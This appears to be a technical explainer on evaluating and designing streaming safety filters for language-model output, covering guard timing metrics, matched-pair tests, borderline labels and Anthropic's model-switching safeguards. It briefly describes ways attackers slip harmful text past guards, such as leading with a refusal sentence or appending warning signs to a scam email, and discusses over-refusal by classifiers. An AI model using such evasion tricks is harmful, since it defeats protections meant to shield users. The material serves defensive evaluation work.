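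The rate can vary just as much within one subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons guards wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder set written by specialists. In the ordinary conversations described earlier, the same project measured an increase in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points. Larger guards generally made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions at the same level of protection, so the researchers think smaller ones don't understand enough chemistry. The 26% rate is probably tolerable in a general chatbot, where few users ask such questions, but not in a product for research chemists.

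Measuring a very low rate of false stops takes many acceptable answers. If a guard makes no false stops on n acceptable answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A perfect result on the 368 acceptable answers in XSTest-Response would show only that the rate is below about 0.8%. Showing that it is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 acceptable answers with no false stops.

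Missed harm is even harder to measure in ordinary traffic. The guard in the example misses 50 harmful answers in a million, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 passed answers to find one. Estimates of recall therefore have to come from test sets that contain many harmful answers, even if those answers differ from the ones a product's users will see.

### Measuring when the filter stops

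Recall counts even late stops as successes, so developers need to test timing separately. They measure it in several ways, which can rank the same filters in opposite orders. Suppose a recorded answer has 400 tokens in 20 equal sentences, and the harm begins at token 201. Filter A stops at token 5, filter B at token 205 and filter C at token 260.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
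| Stops within the first two sentences | yes | no | no |
| Share of the answer read before stopping | 1% | 51% | 65% |
| Stops by the end of the first harmful sentence | yes | yes | no |
| Tokens from onset to stop | −196 | +4 | +59 |

*SentGuard* uses the two-sentence measure, Li and colleagues use the share of the answer read, and Kavumba and colleagues use the end of the first harmful sentence. Filter A does at least as well as filter B on all three measures, even though filter A stopped when the answer contained nothing harmful. Only the distance from the onset shows that filter B had the best timing. Testers should report the spread of that distance as well as its average, because a stop 50 tokens early and another 50 tokens late average to zero.

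Kavumba and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 unsafe answers they used to test StreamGuard, counting disputed text as unsafe. Human annotators had marked the first harmful sentence in each answer.

| Guard | Parameters | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 8 billion | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard | 1 billion | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
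| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6 billion | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% |

The larger StreamGuard leads in on-time stops by about 22 answers. A more serious problem is that the harmful sentence comes first in 91% of the answers. Since every answer is unsafe and early stops count as on time, a filter that stopped everything at the first token would score 100%. Only about 73 answers open with a harmless sentence, too few to affect the overall figures much. This may help explain why StreamGuard's smallest Llama version was on time about as often as one eight times its size.

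On-time stop rates mean little without false-positive rates, because a guard can stop more responses on time by flagging text more readily. When Kavumba and colleagues based StreamGuard's training labels on the worst sampled continuation instead of the average, on-time stops rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false positives on XSTest-Response also rose, from 4.5% to 6.8%. With the mildest continuation as the label, on-time stops fell to 82.5% and false positives to 4.1%. The main version's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream does not seem to come from flagging more readily, since the two 8-billion-parameter guards had nearly equal false-positive rates on that set, 4.5% and 4.6%.

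Reporting the stopping point as a position in the text also leaves out the time the guard needs to decide. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the guards they tested, which is 24% to 97% of the time the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes to write a token. Each decision would therefore arrive before the next token, but the slowest guard would have almost no margin on a busy server.

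### Two answers to the same request

Lenin and colleagues built a test that a filter cannot pass by stopping everything early. It has 332 pairs of answers, and both answers in a pair respond to the same request. One turns harmful partway through, and the other, its "safe twin", never does. A guard handles the pair correctly only if it flags the harmful answer and passes the twin. HaloGuard's base version, before the researchers corrected it, gave these results:

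| Base guard's verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged only the harmful answer | 13.9% |
| Flagged both | 45.8% |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% |
| Flagged only the safe twin | none |

This guard had an average F1 of 72.8% on the usual test sets. Random verdicts would be right on both answers in 25% of the pairs, wrong on both in another 25%, and the same for both answers in the remaining 50%. The base guard gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of the pairs. On the harmful answers, it first stopped a median of 40 tokens before the onset. Both results suggest that it was mostly judging the request, which the two answers share.

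The researchers also argue that a guard that read the answers would sometimes reverse the verdicts on a pair, so the absence of such errors suggests that this one didn't read them. That inference is weak, because a guard that looked only at the request would always give both answers the same verdict. This one gave them different verdicts in about 46 pairs and was right in all of them, so it apparently did use the answers, though far too little.

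The false positives of an intermediate version provide better evidence. Of these, 37% occurred within the first three tokens of the answer. This version scored the first token at 0.59 on answers it wrongly flagged, compared with 0.24 on other acceptable answers. One token contains too little text to explain that difference, so most of it must come from the request.

The cause was that almost all the unsafe answers in the first round of training were harmful from the start (see the previous section). The researchers tried to fix this by relabelling about 19,000 borderline answers as safe, without adding unsafe answers on the same topics. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

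The second round of training therefore paired every safe answer with an unsafe one of similar length and vocabulary. In an early attempt, different models wrote the safe and unsafe answers. The share of pairs handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they then had the same model write both answers in each pair. The test results also call for caution, because the researchers produced the 332 test pairs with the same process as the corrective training data. The pairs share no requests with that data, but a guard trained on it still has an advantage.

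The correction also has a price. The corrected model squeezes its scores closer together, so no single threshold separates safe from unsafe answers as well as before. The researchers restored the separation by averaging its weights with the base guard's, but this undid part of the repair. In an earlier round of the work, they compared an equal average with the corrected model alone:

| Version | Detection of harm that begins mid-answer | Average F1 on the public test sets |
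|---|---|---|
| Equal average of base and corrected models | 47.6% | 81.0% |
| Corrected model alone | 72.6% | 76.3% |

The released guard is also an equal average, although it comes from a later round and its detection rate may differ. Someone who chose between these two versions by F1 would pick the one that misses about half of the harm that starts partway through. Lenin and colleagues say that operators who care most about catching harm early may prefer to give the corrected model more weight.

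### Foresight or shortcut

Developers often present early stopping as an achievement. Li and colleagues report that their monitor needed 18% of the tokens on average. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. A guard could get such results by predicting harm before it appears, by reacting to the request or a suspicious word, or by finding harm that was there from the start.

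FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues used, contains a lot of early harm. Its harmful answers to harmful requests average 21 sentences and 416 words, and 46% of the sentences are harmful. If those sentences were placed at random, the first would typically be around the second sentence, a tenth of the way into the answer. Consistent with this, the researchers found harmful words spread roughly evenly through the answers. Stopping after 18% of an answer, or about 75 words, could therefore mean stopping well after the harm begins. The 18% result is good evidence that the monitor spares readers most of a harmful answer, but it does little to show that the monitor can predict harm before it appears.

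Fang and colleagues instead compared where three guards stopped with where harm began, using 300 answers in which human annotators had marked the first harmful token. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor stopped near the beginning of answers much more often than harm appeared there, which the researchers attribute to overreaction to keywords. The stopping positions of their own guard, NExT-Guard, closely followed the human marks.

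This finding supports the shortcut explanation, but not very strongly. Fang and colleagues were testing a competing product, and they chose answers in which the harm was easy to locate. They also compared the distribution of stops with the distribution of onsets, which a guard could match even if it stopped far too early in one answer and far too late in another. An early stop also doesn't identify the cause by itself, because a guard that had correctly predicted the harm would stop before the annotators' mark too.

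Kavumba and colleagues argue that a filter should predict harm before it appears in the text. Their example is an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". This opening contains no instructions yet, but most continuations would be harmful, and a filter that waits for explicit harm will release some of it. StreamGuard learns from sampled continuations, so it should give this opening a high score and a neutral opening such as "The" a low one. It is then predicting harm, provided the score depends on what the model has written.

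The experiments by Mishra and colleagues give this view some support. Of the 6,000 requests, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. The request alone therefore doesn't determine whether the answer will be harmful. The opening of the answer is often far more informative, because refusals tend to begin with "I can't help with" and compliant answers with "Sure! Here is how".

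The researchers tested how quickly this information builds up. They trained five classifiers on requests with complete answers, then showed them only the beginning of each answer. They measured performance by AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of harmful answers in their data. After seeing 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-text score.

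For four of the five classifiers, that result is less impressive than it sounds, because they reached 55% to 72% of their full score with the request alone. Their precision was 46% to 49% with the request alone and 58% to 64% with the full answer. Llama Guard, the fifth classifier, scored 0.052 with the request alone, barely better than guessing, and 0.885 with the full answer. Nearly all of its performance after 30% of the text must have come from reading the answer, which shows that early detection does not have to depend on judging the request.

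But the task may have made early detection easier. The language model that labelled the answers had to decide whether each one complied with a malicious intent, and compliance often shows in the first few words. An answer that begins with harmless background and becomes dangerous in its fifth paragraph is harder to catch early. Lenin and colleagues found that attackers could get past an earlier version of their guard by putting one sentence of refusal or a long harmless passage before the harmful text. A guard that relies on how models usually comply or refuse will fail when an attacker changes that pattern.

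Even a well-founded prediction can be wrong about a particular answer. Suppose StreamGuard's score is perfectly accurate, every continuation is either fully harmful or fully harmless, and a filter stops every answer whose score reaches 0.75. Of the answers stopped at exactly 0.75, one in four would have turned out acceptable. The operator would also have little evidence to show a user who complained, since the text written so far might break no rule. Stopping answers this way may be reasonable for a policy on weapons, but it is hard to justify for mild insults.

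The evidence favours foresight when a model openly complies with a harmful request, and the shortcut when an answer changes course later. A practical way to tell them apart is to test the guard on a safe answer and a harmful answer to the same request. If the guard stops both within the first few tokens, its decision is based on the request. If it stops the safe answer at an alarming word, its decision is based on vocabulary. If it passes the safe answer and stops the harmful one shortly before the harmful content begins, it is fair to call that foresight.

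### A short test procedure

An assessor can run most of these checks on recorded answers in an afternoon or two, apart from collecting and labelling them.

1. Collect several thousand answers from ordinary traffic to measure false stops. Separately, collect matched pairs in which the harm begins at different points, answers that refuse and then comply, and harmful answers of one to three tokens. Have the same model write both answers in each pair.
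2. Ask two people to mark the first harmful sentence in each harmful answer, and the first harmful token where they can agree on one. Set aside the answers on which they disagree about the sentence.
3. Fix the thresholds and the stopping rule on other answers. Then replay the test answers through the complete filter, using the same buffer and release settings as in the product.
4. For each answer, record where the guard first met the rule and the last token that the reader would have received. These differ if the filter releases text while a check is running. Let the guard read to the end as well, to separate premature stops from answers that it would flag anyway.
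5. Report the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, the four possible results for the matched pairs, and the median and the worst 5% of leaks in tokens. Give the results for late onsets separately, so that the many answers with harm in the first sentence don't hide them.
6. Replay the same text in different chunks: one token at a time, in sentences, in 200-token chunks, and with several sets of random cuts. The filter may stop at a slightly different point if it acts only at the end of a chunk, but any change from "safe" to "unsafe" needs an explanation.
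7. After launch, take a random sample of stopped answers and let the model finish them on the server without releasing the text. This shows how many would have remained acceptable, which the interrupted answers alone cannot show.

Replaying the text with different chunks can reveal simple programming errors. Suppose the filter should stop after two scores in a row of at least 0.70, but it mistakenly discards the previous score at the start of each chunk. If all seven tokens from the earlier example arrive together, the score of 0.98 is followed by 0.80 and the filter stops. If one chunk ends after token 6, the filter discards the 0.98 before it scores token 7, so all seven tokens pass.

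## Handling borderline text

A filter that can only release or stop text has to treat every doubtful passage as either acceptable or forbidden. Some passages are doubtful because the model hasn't finished writing them, while others would still be doubtful if the filter had the complete answer and unlimited time to assess it. These cases need different remedies, so an operator needs to know why a passage is doubtful before deciding what the filter should do.

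### Three causes

An answer about the Linux operating system might begin, "The easiest way to kill a child". This prefix is ambiguous, but the next word, "process", resolves the ambiguity. Programmers call a program started by another program a "child", and they "kill" a program when they stop it.

Other texts are borderline even when the guard has all the text it needs, because it is unclear how much detail the policy allows. For example, a policy might let a chatbot explain how locks work but not teach readers to open them without a key. An answer explains that a key lifts a row of spring-loaded pins to the right height, and adds that a lock pick lifts them one at a time. The detail about the lock pick would interest a curious reader, but it could also be the start of a lock-picking lesson.

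Lenin and colleagues train HaloGuard 2.0 to distinguish analysis of a harmful subject from a usable procedure by giving it acceptable answers that use the subject's vocabulary at several levels of detail. For example, an acceptable answer to a request for arson techniques can explain how investigators examine a fire. The researchers concede that people sometimes disagree about this distinction. In the first round of training, they left out any answer on which two judges disagreed, so the guard had no direct training on some of the hardest cases.

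Two reasonable policies can classify the same text differently. Suppose a user asks for a rude joke about a friend's cooking for a birthday speech, and the model writes that his lasagne should come with a lawyer. HaloGuard's policy treats rude text as safe if it gives no practical help with causing harm. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists insults and offensive language among "unethical acts". If the two guards return different verdicts on the joke, neither is necessarily wrong. A comedy app and a reading tutor for small children have good reason to choose different policies.

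Waiting for more text helps only when the text is borderline because its prefix is ambiguous. If the difficulty is deciding how much detail to allow, the limit needs a clearer written rule and training examples on both sides of it. If two policies conflict, someone needs to choose between them.

### A scam email and its explanation

A single answer can raise more than one of these problems. A librarian who teaches a course on internet safety asks for a sample scam email, and the model writes:

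> Your parcel is on hold. Pay the £1.99 redelivery fee within 24 hours or we will return it to the sender.

It then continues: "This message has two warning signs. The short deadline discourages you from checking with the delivery company, and the fee is so small that many people pay without thinking."

An answer might write out a scam message and then explain its warning signs. Before the explanation begins, the prefix is a usable scam message. Another answer to the same request could start with exactly the same words and then recommend the best time of day to send them. A guard has to give the two prefixes the same score because they are identical, so it can at best estimate how such answers usually continue. Under the labelling method that Kavumba and colleagues use, if 4 of 16 sampled continuations helped the sender and the other 12 explained the warning signs, the prefix would get a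 label of 0.25.

Holding the message until the model has written one more sentence would add little delay here. "This message has two warning signs" is about seven tokens, which the model can write in less than a fifth of a second at 50 tokens a second.

A reader can still copy the message and ignore the explanation, so the operator has to decide when an explanation makes a sample acceptable. An explanation is a reasonable basis for allowing a two-sentence parcel scam that anyone could write, but a much weaker one for allowing a polished email that impersonates a particular bank and includes a working link. If the policy forbids that email even with an explanation, waiting for one doesn't improve the filter's decision. Attackers can also ask for a list of warning signs at the end just to get the email past the filter.

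### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "Controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The Qwen team had too few examples of such text, so it devised a way to find more in its existing data.

The team had noticed that the mixture of training examples changes how tolerant a guard becomes. A guard that learned from twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones accepted some borderline texts that it had flagged after training on equal numbers. The team therefore split its training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. This made one model lenient and the other severe. Both then labelled the second half. Where they agreed, the text kept that label, and where they conflicted, it became "Controversial". The team repeated the process with the halves swapped,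 then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct errors in the labels. (The technical report contradicts itself about which mixture produces the severe model, but the method only requires the two to lean in opposite directions.)

A text is labeled "Controversial" if changing the training mixture reverses the guard's verdict. This identifies text near the guard's decision boundary, but not why it is there. The text may contain a disputed amount of detail or fall under a disputed policy, or the models may handle its subject badly.

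The "Controversial" label is also a poor guide to whether the filter should wait for more text. When the team trained the streaming version, it gave every token from the onset onward the label of the whole answer. A token labeled "Controversial" therefore suggests that the finished answer will be debatable, so waiting may not help. The "uncertain" label in SentGuard's training data is closer to a signal to wait, because it marks prefixes that don't yet contain enough evidence.

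### Strict and loose settings

Operators can treat "Controversial" text as unsafe, which the Qwen team calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode. The table shows F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard.

| Test set | Text judged | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | requests | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| ToxicChat | requests | 73.0% | 81.7% |
| Aegis | requests | 85.9% | 75.5% |
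| Aegis 2.0 | requests | 86.6% | 80.2% |
| SafeRLHF | answers | 67.6% | 64.3% |
| BeaverTails | answers | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| WildGuardTest | answers | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen's Chinese political set | answers | 89.7% | 68.5% |

On requests, the better setting depends on how strictly the test set is labelled. Loose mode scores 11 points higher than strict mode on OpenAI Moderation, whose labels are permissive, and 10 points lower on Aegis, whose labels are strict. Across all seven English request sets, Kavumba and colleagues list averages of 86.2% for strict mode and 85.9% for loose. The Qwen team's headline average is 89.1%, but it uses whichever setting scored better on each set. An operator can get that benefit only if it knows in advance which policy its product follows, which it could learn by labelling a few hundred of its own texts.

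A guard with only two labels offers a single compromise between strict and loose screening. The team trained a version of its 4-billion-parameter guard for complete text without the middle label, and it scored 70.2% on OpenAI Moderation and 86.1% on Aegis. With the middle label, loose mode scored 80.2% on OpenAI Moderation and strict mode scored 90.9% on Aegis.

The choice matters much less for English answers. On the seven sets the team used, the streaming guard's two settings never differ by more than 3.3 points. The team suggests that the creators of request datasets disagree about how much to trust the model. Some let a borderline request through and expect a safe answer, while others prefer to block it at the start. A finished answer can be judged with less guesswork, so someone building an output filter should not expect the choice of setting to bring the large gains seen on requests.

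Politics is an exception. On the team's own set of 4,038 Chinese answers about politically sensitive subjects, strict mode scores 21 points higher, so the guard must have given the middle label to many answers that the team considers harmful. An operator who views political speech differently might prefer the lower-scoring setting.

The effect on false stops is unclear. When Kavumba and colleagues ran the same guard on XSTest-Response, it wrongly flagged 4.9% of the acceptable answers in strict mode and 5.4% in loose mode. By definition, strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags and more, so its rate should not be lower. The difference is only about two answers out of 368, but the two rows may be swapped, or the test may have applied the settings differently.

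On the 813 unsafe answers used to test timing, loose mode missed 9.7% and strict mode missed 6.3%. This time the difference is in the expected direction, but the comparison favours strict mode because the annotators marked the first sentence that was "unsafe or controversial". Loose mode can therefore be penalised for passing text that it is supposed to pass.

### When the test may be wrong

Lenin and colleagues checked 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 against their company's written policy. They judged that the guard was wrong in 66.6% of cases, the test's label was wrong in 19.4%, and the test followed a different policy in 18.1%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes.

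The researchers had an interest in blaming the tests, and they used their own policy as the standard. The line between a wrong label and a different policy is also blurry, and a test's creators might defend a label that the company calls a mistake. But even if the true share of disputed errors were half as large, it would matter when comparing guards whose F1 scores differ by two or three points. Trying to train away every error would teach a guard to copy wrong labels and follow several incompatible policies at once. The researchers removed both kinds of disputed error before they built their corrective training data.

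Correcting false alarms can make a guard miss more harmful text. As described earlier, HaloGuard lost 17 points of recall when the researchers relabelled borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. An operator could easily repeat this mistake by taking the wrongly blocked texts that users complain about and training the guard on them as safe examples. Users rarely complain about harmful text that got through, so the operator would have to add the harmful counterparts separately.

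### Choosing a response

A guard only supplies a signal, and the application determines the response. The application can handle borderline text in several ways that are milder than stopping the output.

| Response | Suitable for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and keep a record | mild text, or policies under dispute | the reader sees the text anyway |
| Wait for more text | an ambiguous prefix | a short delay, if the text is still held |
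| Send to review | text near a limit on detail | minutes or hours if a person does it |
| Pass to a less capable model | subjects where the danger comes from the model's ability | a weaker answer and a second wait |
| Stop | text that is clearly and seriously harmful | a false stop if the guard is wrong |

A system that waits for more text before judging a borderline passage needs a limit, such as two more sentences, and a decision about what to do if the passage is still ambiguous at that point. Without a limit, a long ambiguous passage would make a streaming product hold back the whole answer. The stopping rule sets the scores and counts that trigger each response.

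Human review is too slow for a live chat, except as a check afterwards. Lenin and colleagues mention sending the answer to review once it is finished, but by then the reader has already received it. When nobody is waiting for the text, as with product descriptions that a shop will publish the next day, a reviewer can decide before release. A record of borderline text is useful even when nobody reads it immediately, because it shows how often each kind occurs and whether the written policy needs changing.

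Software between the guard and the application can discard the middle label. *Qwen3 Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes a library that converts the guard's verdict into pass or fail. "Controversial" text passes only if the developer turns strict mode off. The library also returns the original label and a risk score, which is 0.5 for "Controversial", but an application that reads only the pass-or-fail value can't handle such text as a separate category. If the library can't interpret the guard's reply, it returns a fail, which is the safer default for serious harms.

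### Claude Fable 5

When Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, receives a borderline request, Anthropic passes it to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners. Fable 5 is open to the public but has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (copying a model by training another on its output), and work on building the most advanced language models.

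Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that if a classifier fires, one of the company's Opus models answers the same request in the same conversation. As of October 2026, this is usually Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user changes it back. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the API have to set up the switch themselves.

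The Opus model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. These safeguards are necessary because the model writes a new answer, which the check on Fable 5 has not covered.

Fable 5's safeguards act mainly on requests, so they are only partly a case of output filtering. The help page describes checks on every request, including files, web search results and other material the model reads, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a switch. But it also has separate billing rules for blocks before any output and blocks "midstream", after the answer has begun. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* likewise describes classifiers that detect either a request for a restricted biology task or a harmful output. The published descriptions don't show how many switches come from requests and how many from outputs.

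Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch and was switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. The question is harmless, so the check on requests probably caused the false alarm, although the article doesn't establish this. If it did, waiting for more of the answer would not have helped, because the false alarm happened before the answer began.

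Anthropic originally planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Critics objected that this would mislead researchers who were testing the model and make its other answers harder to trust. Within two days, Anthropic reversed course and chose a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead. "We made the wrong tradeoff", the company said in a statement to *Wired*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Attackers can use a visible switch to learn which wording triggered the classifier, but legitimate users who aren't told that their answer was made worse have no reason to look for a better one.

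### Caution and its cost

How cautious a filter should be depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Suppose p is the chance that a flagged text is really dangerous, H is the harm that intervening would prevent, and C is the cost to a legitimate user of intervening by mistake. Intervening is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If releasing a harmful text is as bad as stopping a harmless one, as it might be for a mild insult, the filter should be more than 50% sure that a text is harmful before stopping it. If releasing the harmful text is 10,000 times worse, a chance of about 0.01% is enough, even though nearly all the texts flagged at that level would be harmless. Mistakenly passing a harmless request to another model is less bad than stopping the response, because the user still gets an answer. The filter can therefore switch models on weaker evidence than it would need for a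 refusal, provided that the second model can't supply the same dangerous help.

Anthropic argues for caution on the grounds that H is very large for Fable 5. The system card concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in chemical and biological work. Mythos 5 without safeguards also scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing software exploits. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, which suggests that the switch works. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

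Anthropic said that switches to Opus happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the trade publication CMOtech UK. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is a good trade-off because Anthropic would not have released the model without safeguards, and the public would have had to use Opus all the time.

That argument is convincing for most users, but the switches are spread unevenly across users. Anthropic warns on its help page that a large fraction of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses will trigger a switch, and it advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. A toxicologist may therefore get Opus for most of the working day. The 5% also includes both correct and mistaken switches, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm.

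False alarms can also cost users money. If the biology classifier blocks a request before any output, Anthropic still charges for it, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked this way pays for both the refusal and the answer from Opus. Anthropic also charges for distillation and language-model development requests blocked at this stage, but not for cybersecurity requests. It says that its false-positive rates are lowest in the three categories where it charges.

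Nobody has measured H or C, so a company can justify almost any number of false alarms by assuming a large enough H. But even a large H does not justify a switch on "What is protein?", because the answer would not help an attacker. Anthropic could make its caution easier to judge by publishing the share of mistaken switches for each subject and the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers catch.

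Better classifiers can't prevent every mistake, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same words. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes two ways of using information about the person. The classifiers use "account trust signals", and verified organisations can apply for wider access to cybersecurity or life-science help. This should help a pharmaceutical company more than a student or an independent researcher, who may have no organisation to vouch for them.

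## Stopping, withdrawing or rewriting a flagged answer

When a filter flags an answer, the application still has to deal with the text the model has already written. Some of it may be on the reader's screen and some in a buffer. It may also be in the conversation history, which the application sends to the model with each new request. Stopping, withdrawing and rewriting the answer affect these copies differently.

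| Action | What the reader has | What the history should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the answer off | everything released before the stop | the conversation without the flagged turn |
| Withdraw the answer | a notice, plus any copy the reader made | a note that the application withdrew an answer |
| Replace the remainder | the old beginning and a new ending | the same text the reader has |
| Delete a span | the edited text, if the span was still in the buffer | the edited text |
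| Generate again | only the new answer, if the old one was still in the buffer | the new answer |
| Let the model go back | the corrected text, once the application has removed the rest | the corrected text |

If the application erases a harmful answer from the screen but leaves it in the conversation history, a user can type "continue" and the model may carry on from where the answer stopped. But if the history omits text that the user has read, the model won't have the context to answer a question like "What did you mean by step two?"

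### Cutting the answer off

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a stopped answer reaches the developer's program as a normal, successful reply, so a monitoring system that counts only errors will miss it. The reply contains a "refusal" code and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and an explanation that the program can display. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output as incomplete, but it charges for text it has already streamed, as does Microsoft.

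The developer also has to change the conversation history after a refusal. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the whole conversation, because the refusals will otherwise continue. Its sample program clears everything, which is simplest, but a user could lose an hour of work over one flagged paragraph, so removing a single turn is usually better.

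Some refusals don't carry the refusal code. A model can decline in ordinary words, which the program receives as a normal answer. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can end with the same code as a finished one, so the program must also check a separate field for details of the refusal.

The last filter result can arrive after the message that the answer has finished. This happens in one of Microsoft's sample logs from its asynchronous mode, which checks text after releasing it. The answer in that log was harmless, but a program that stopped reading at the "finished" message could miss a result that flags the final sentences, so it should wait for the marker that closes the stream.

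### Withdrawing text from the screen

Microsoft's service reports where the affected range starts and ends so that applications can remove flagged text from the screen, but these positions are approximate and count from the beginning of the request. In the two sample logs, the starting position exceeds the length of the user's question by 30 and 32 characters, probably because the service also counts hidden formatting. A developer who subtracted only the question's length would leave the first 30 or so characters of the answer on the screen. Removing the whole answer is safer than trying to cut out the exact passage.

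Several chatbots have erased answers that users could already see. In February 2023, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot listed destructive acts it might commit. A generic error message then replaced the list. In January 2025, the *Guardian* reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had begun answering a user's question about free speech in China, then replaced its answer with a suggestion to talk about maths, coding and logic instead. ChatGPT did much the same with the name "David Mayer".

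In the Bing and DeepSeek cases, newspapers could still report the contents of the erased answers. Withdrawal removes one copy of the text, but the reader may remember it or have saved a copy or screenshot. Withdrawal can also draw attention to the text. It is still worthwhile for an insult or a disturbing passage, since fewer people will see it and nobody has to keep looking at it. It does much less to contain a password or a set of dangerous instructions.

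Withdrawing an answer may not help if a program has already acted on it. Suppose an agent's answer includes a request to email a customer, and the receiving program sends the email immediately, a second before the filter stops the answer. The email can't be recalled, and it might even be sent twice. When a second Claude model takes over an interrupted answer, Anthropic tells developers to remove anything the first model left unfinished from the history, including requests for the developer's program to act. The second model receives only the text of the partial answer, so it could request the same email again. A program should therefore wait for the final verdict before acting on an answer, even if it shows the text to people immediately.

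### Continuing with another model or starting again

Lenin and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of a flagged answer with a safe completion. Anthropic's fallback system, which passes a refused request to another model, does this when the answer is streaming. The text already sent stays in place, a marker shows where the first model stopped, and the fallback model continues from there. Without streaming, the service omits the partial answer, and the fallback model starts again without seeing it.

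On AWS, developers who write their own retry can either send the original request again or add the partial answer to it so that the new model continues from where the answer stopped. They must retry within five minutes to get the discount that spares them paying twice to process the conversation.

Continuing the answer makes it read more smoothly but keeps whatever the first model had already released. This is fine if the filter stopped the answer before it broke the policy. If the filter stopped it late, the reader gets a normal-looking ending attached to text that breaks the policy, and that text also influences what the new model writes. Starting again avoids both problems, but the reader waits longer and the application has to remove any old text it has already shown.

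*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) replaces only the flagged part of an answer and keeps the approved text before it. A guard checks each "claim", roughly a sentence, as the model completes it. If the guard flags a claim, the system deletes it and the model writes another from the same point. The system stores the guard's computations for the approved text, so the guard doesn't have to process it again. In the researchers' test, this method took less than 5 seconds per answer, while generating ten complete answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds.

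The method assumes that one bad claim makes the whole answer bad. That assumption suits a ban on revealing a password, but the method would delete the librarian's sample scam email before the model could explain the warning signs. The evaluation also measures risk by the guard's own score, so a low result mainly shows that the guard rates the answers as low-risk, and a person might judge them differently.

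Kang and colleagues also claim to prove that the method's answers follow the same distribution as the model's acceptable answers. This seems to be wrong. Suppose a model begins half its answers with opening A, which always leads to an acceptable answer, and half with opening B, which does so one time in ten. Of the model's acceptable answers, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, begin with A. But if the system keeps an approved opening and rewrites only the sentence after it, half the answers will still begin with B. Rewriting one sentence at a time therefore keeps more risky openings than discarding whole answers and starting again.

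### Limiting the number of attempts

An approved opening can also leave the model with few or no acceptable ways to continue. If the model has written "The admin password is" and the policy forbids revealing the password, the next few attempts will probably fail too. When *C-SafeGen* makes too little progress, it adds random disturbances to the model's stored computations to make the next attempt different. The published procedure has no condition for stopping after repeated failures, so a product based on it would need one.

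Each retry also gives the guard another chance to miss a harmful answer. Suppose a model always answers a certain request harmfully, the guard misses 5% of such answers, and retries stop once an answer passes. If the misses are independent, a harmful answer gets through 5% of the time with one attempt, 14% with three and 40% with ten. In practice the increase should be smaller, because the attempts will resemble one another and the guard may keep catching them for the same reason. Even so, more than two or three attempts are hard to justify in a live chat.

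Anthropic lets developers name up to three fallback models, which its service tries in order. If all of them refuse, the service returns the last model's refusal. If a fallback model is overloaded, the service skips it and returns the previous refusal. Anthropic advises setting the limit per request rather than per user turn, because an agent and its helpers may trigger several refusals in one turn. It also warns that resending the request to the same model usually produces another refusal.

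When the attempts run out, the application should show a fixed message that a person wrote in advance. The filter doesn't need to check that message, and the message can't trigger another retry. The failed attempts should stay out of the conversation history, though the operator may want to keep them in a separate log.

### Checking edited text again

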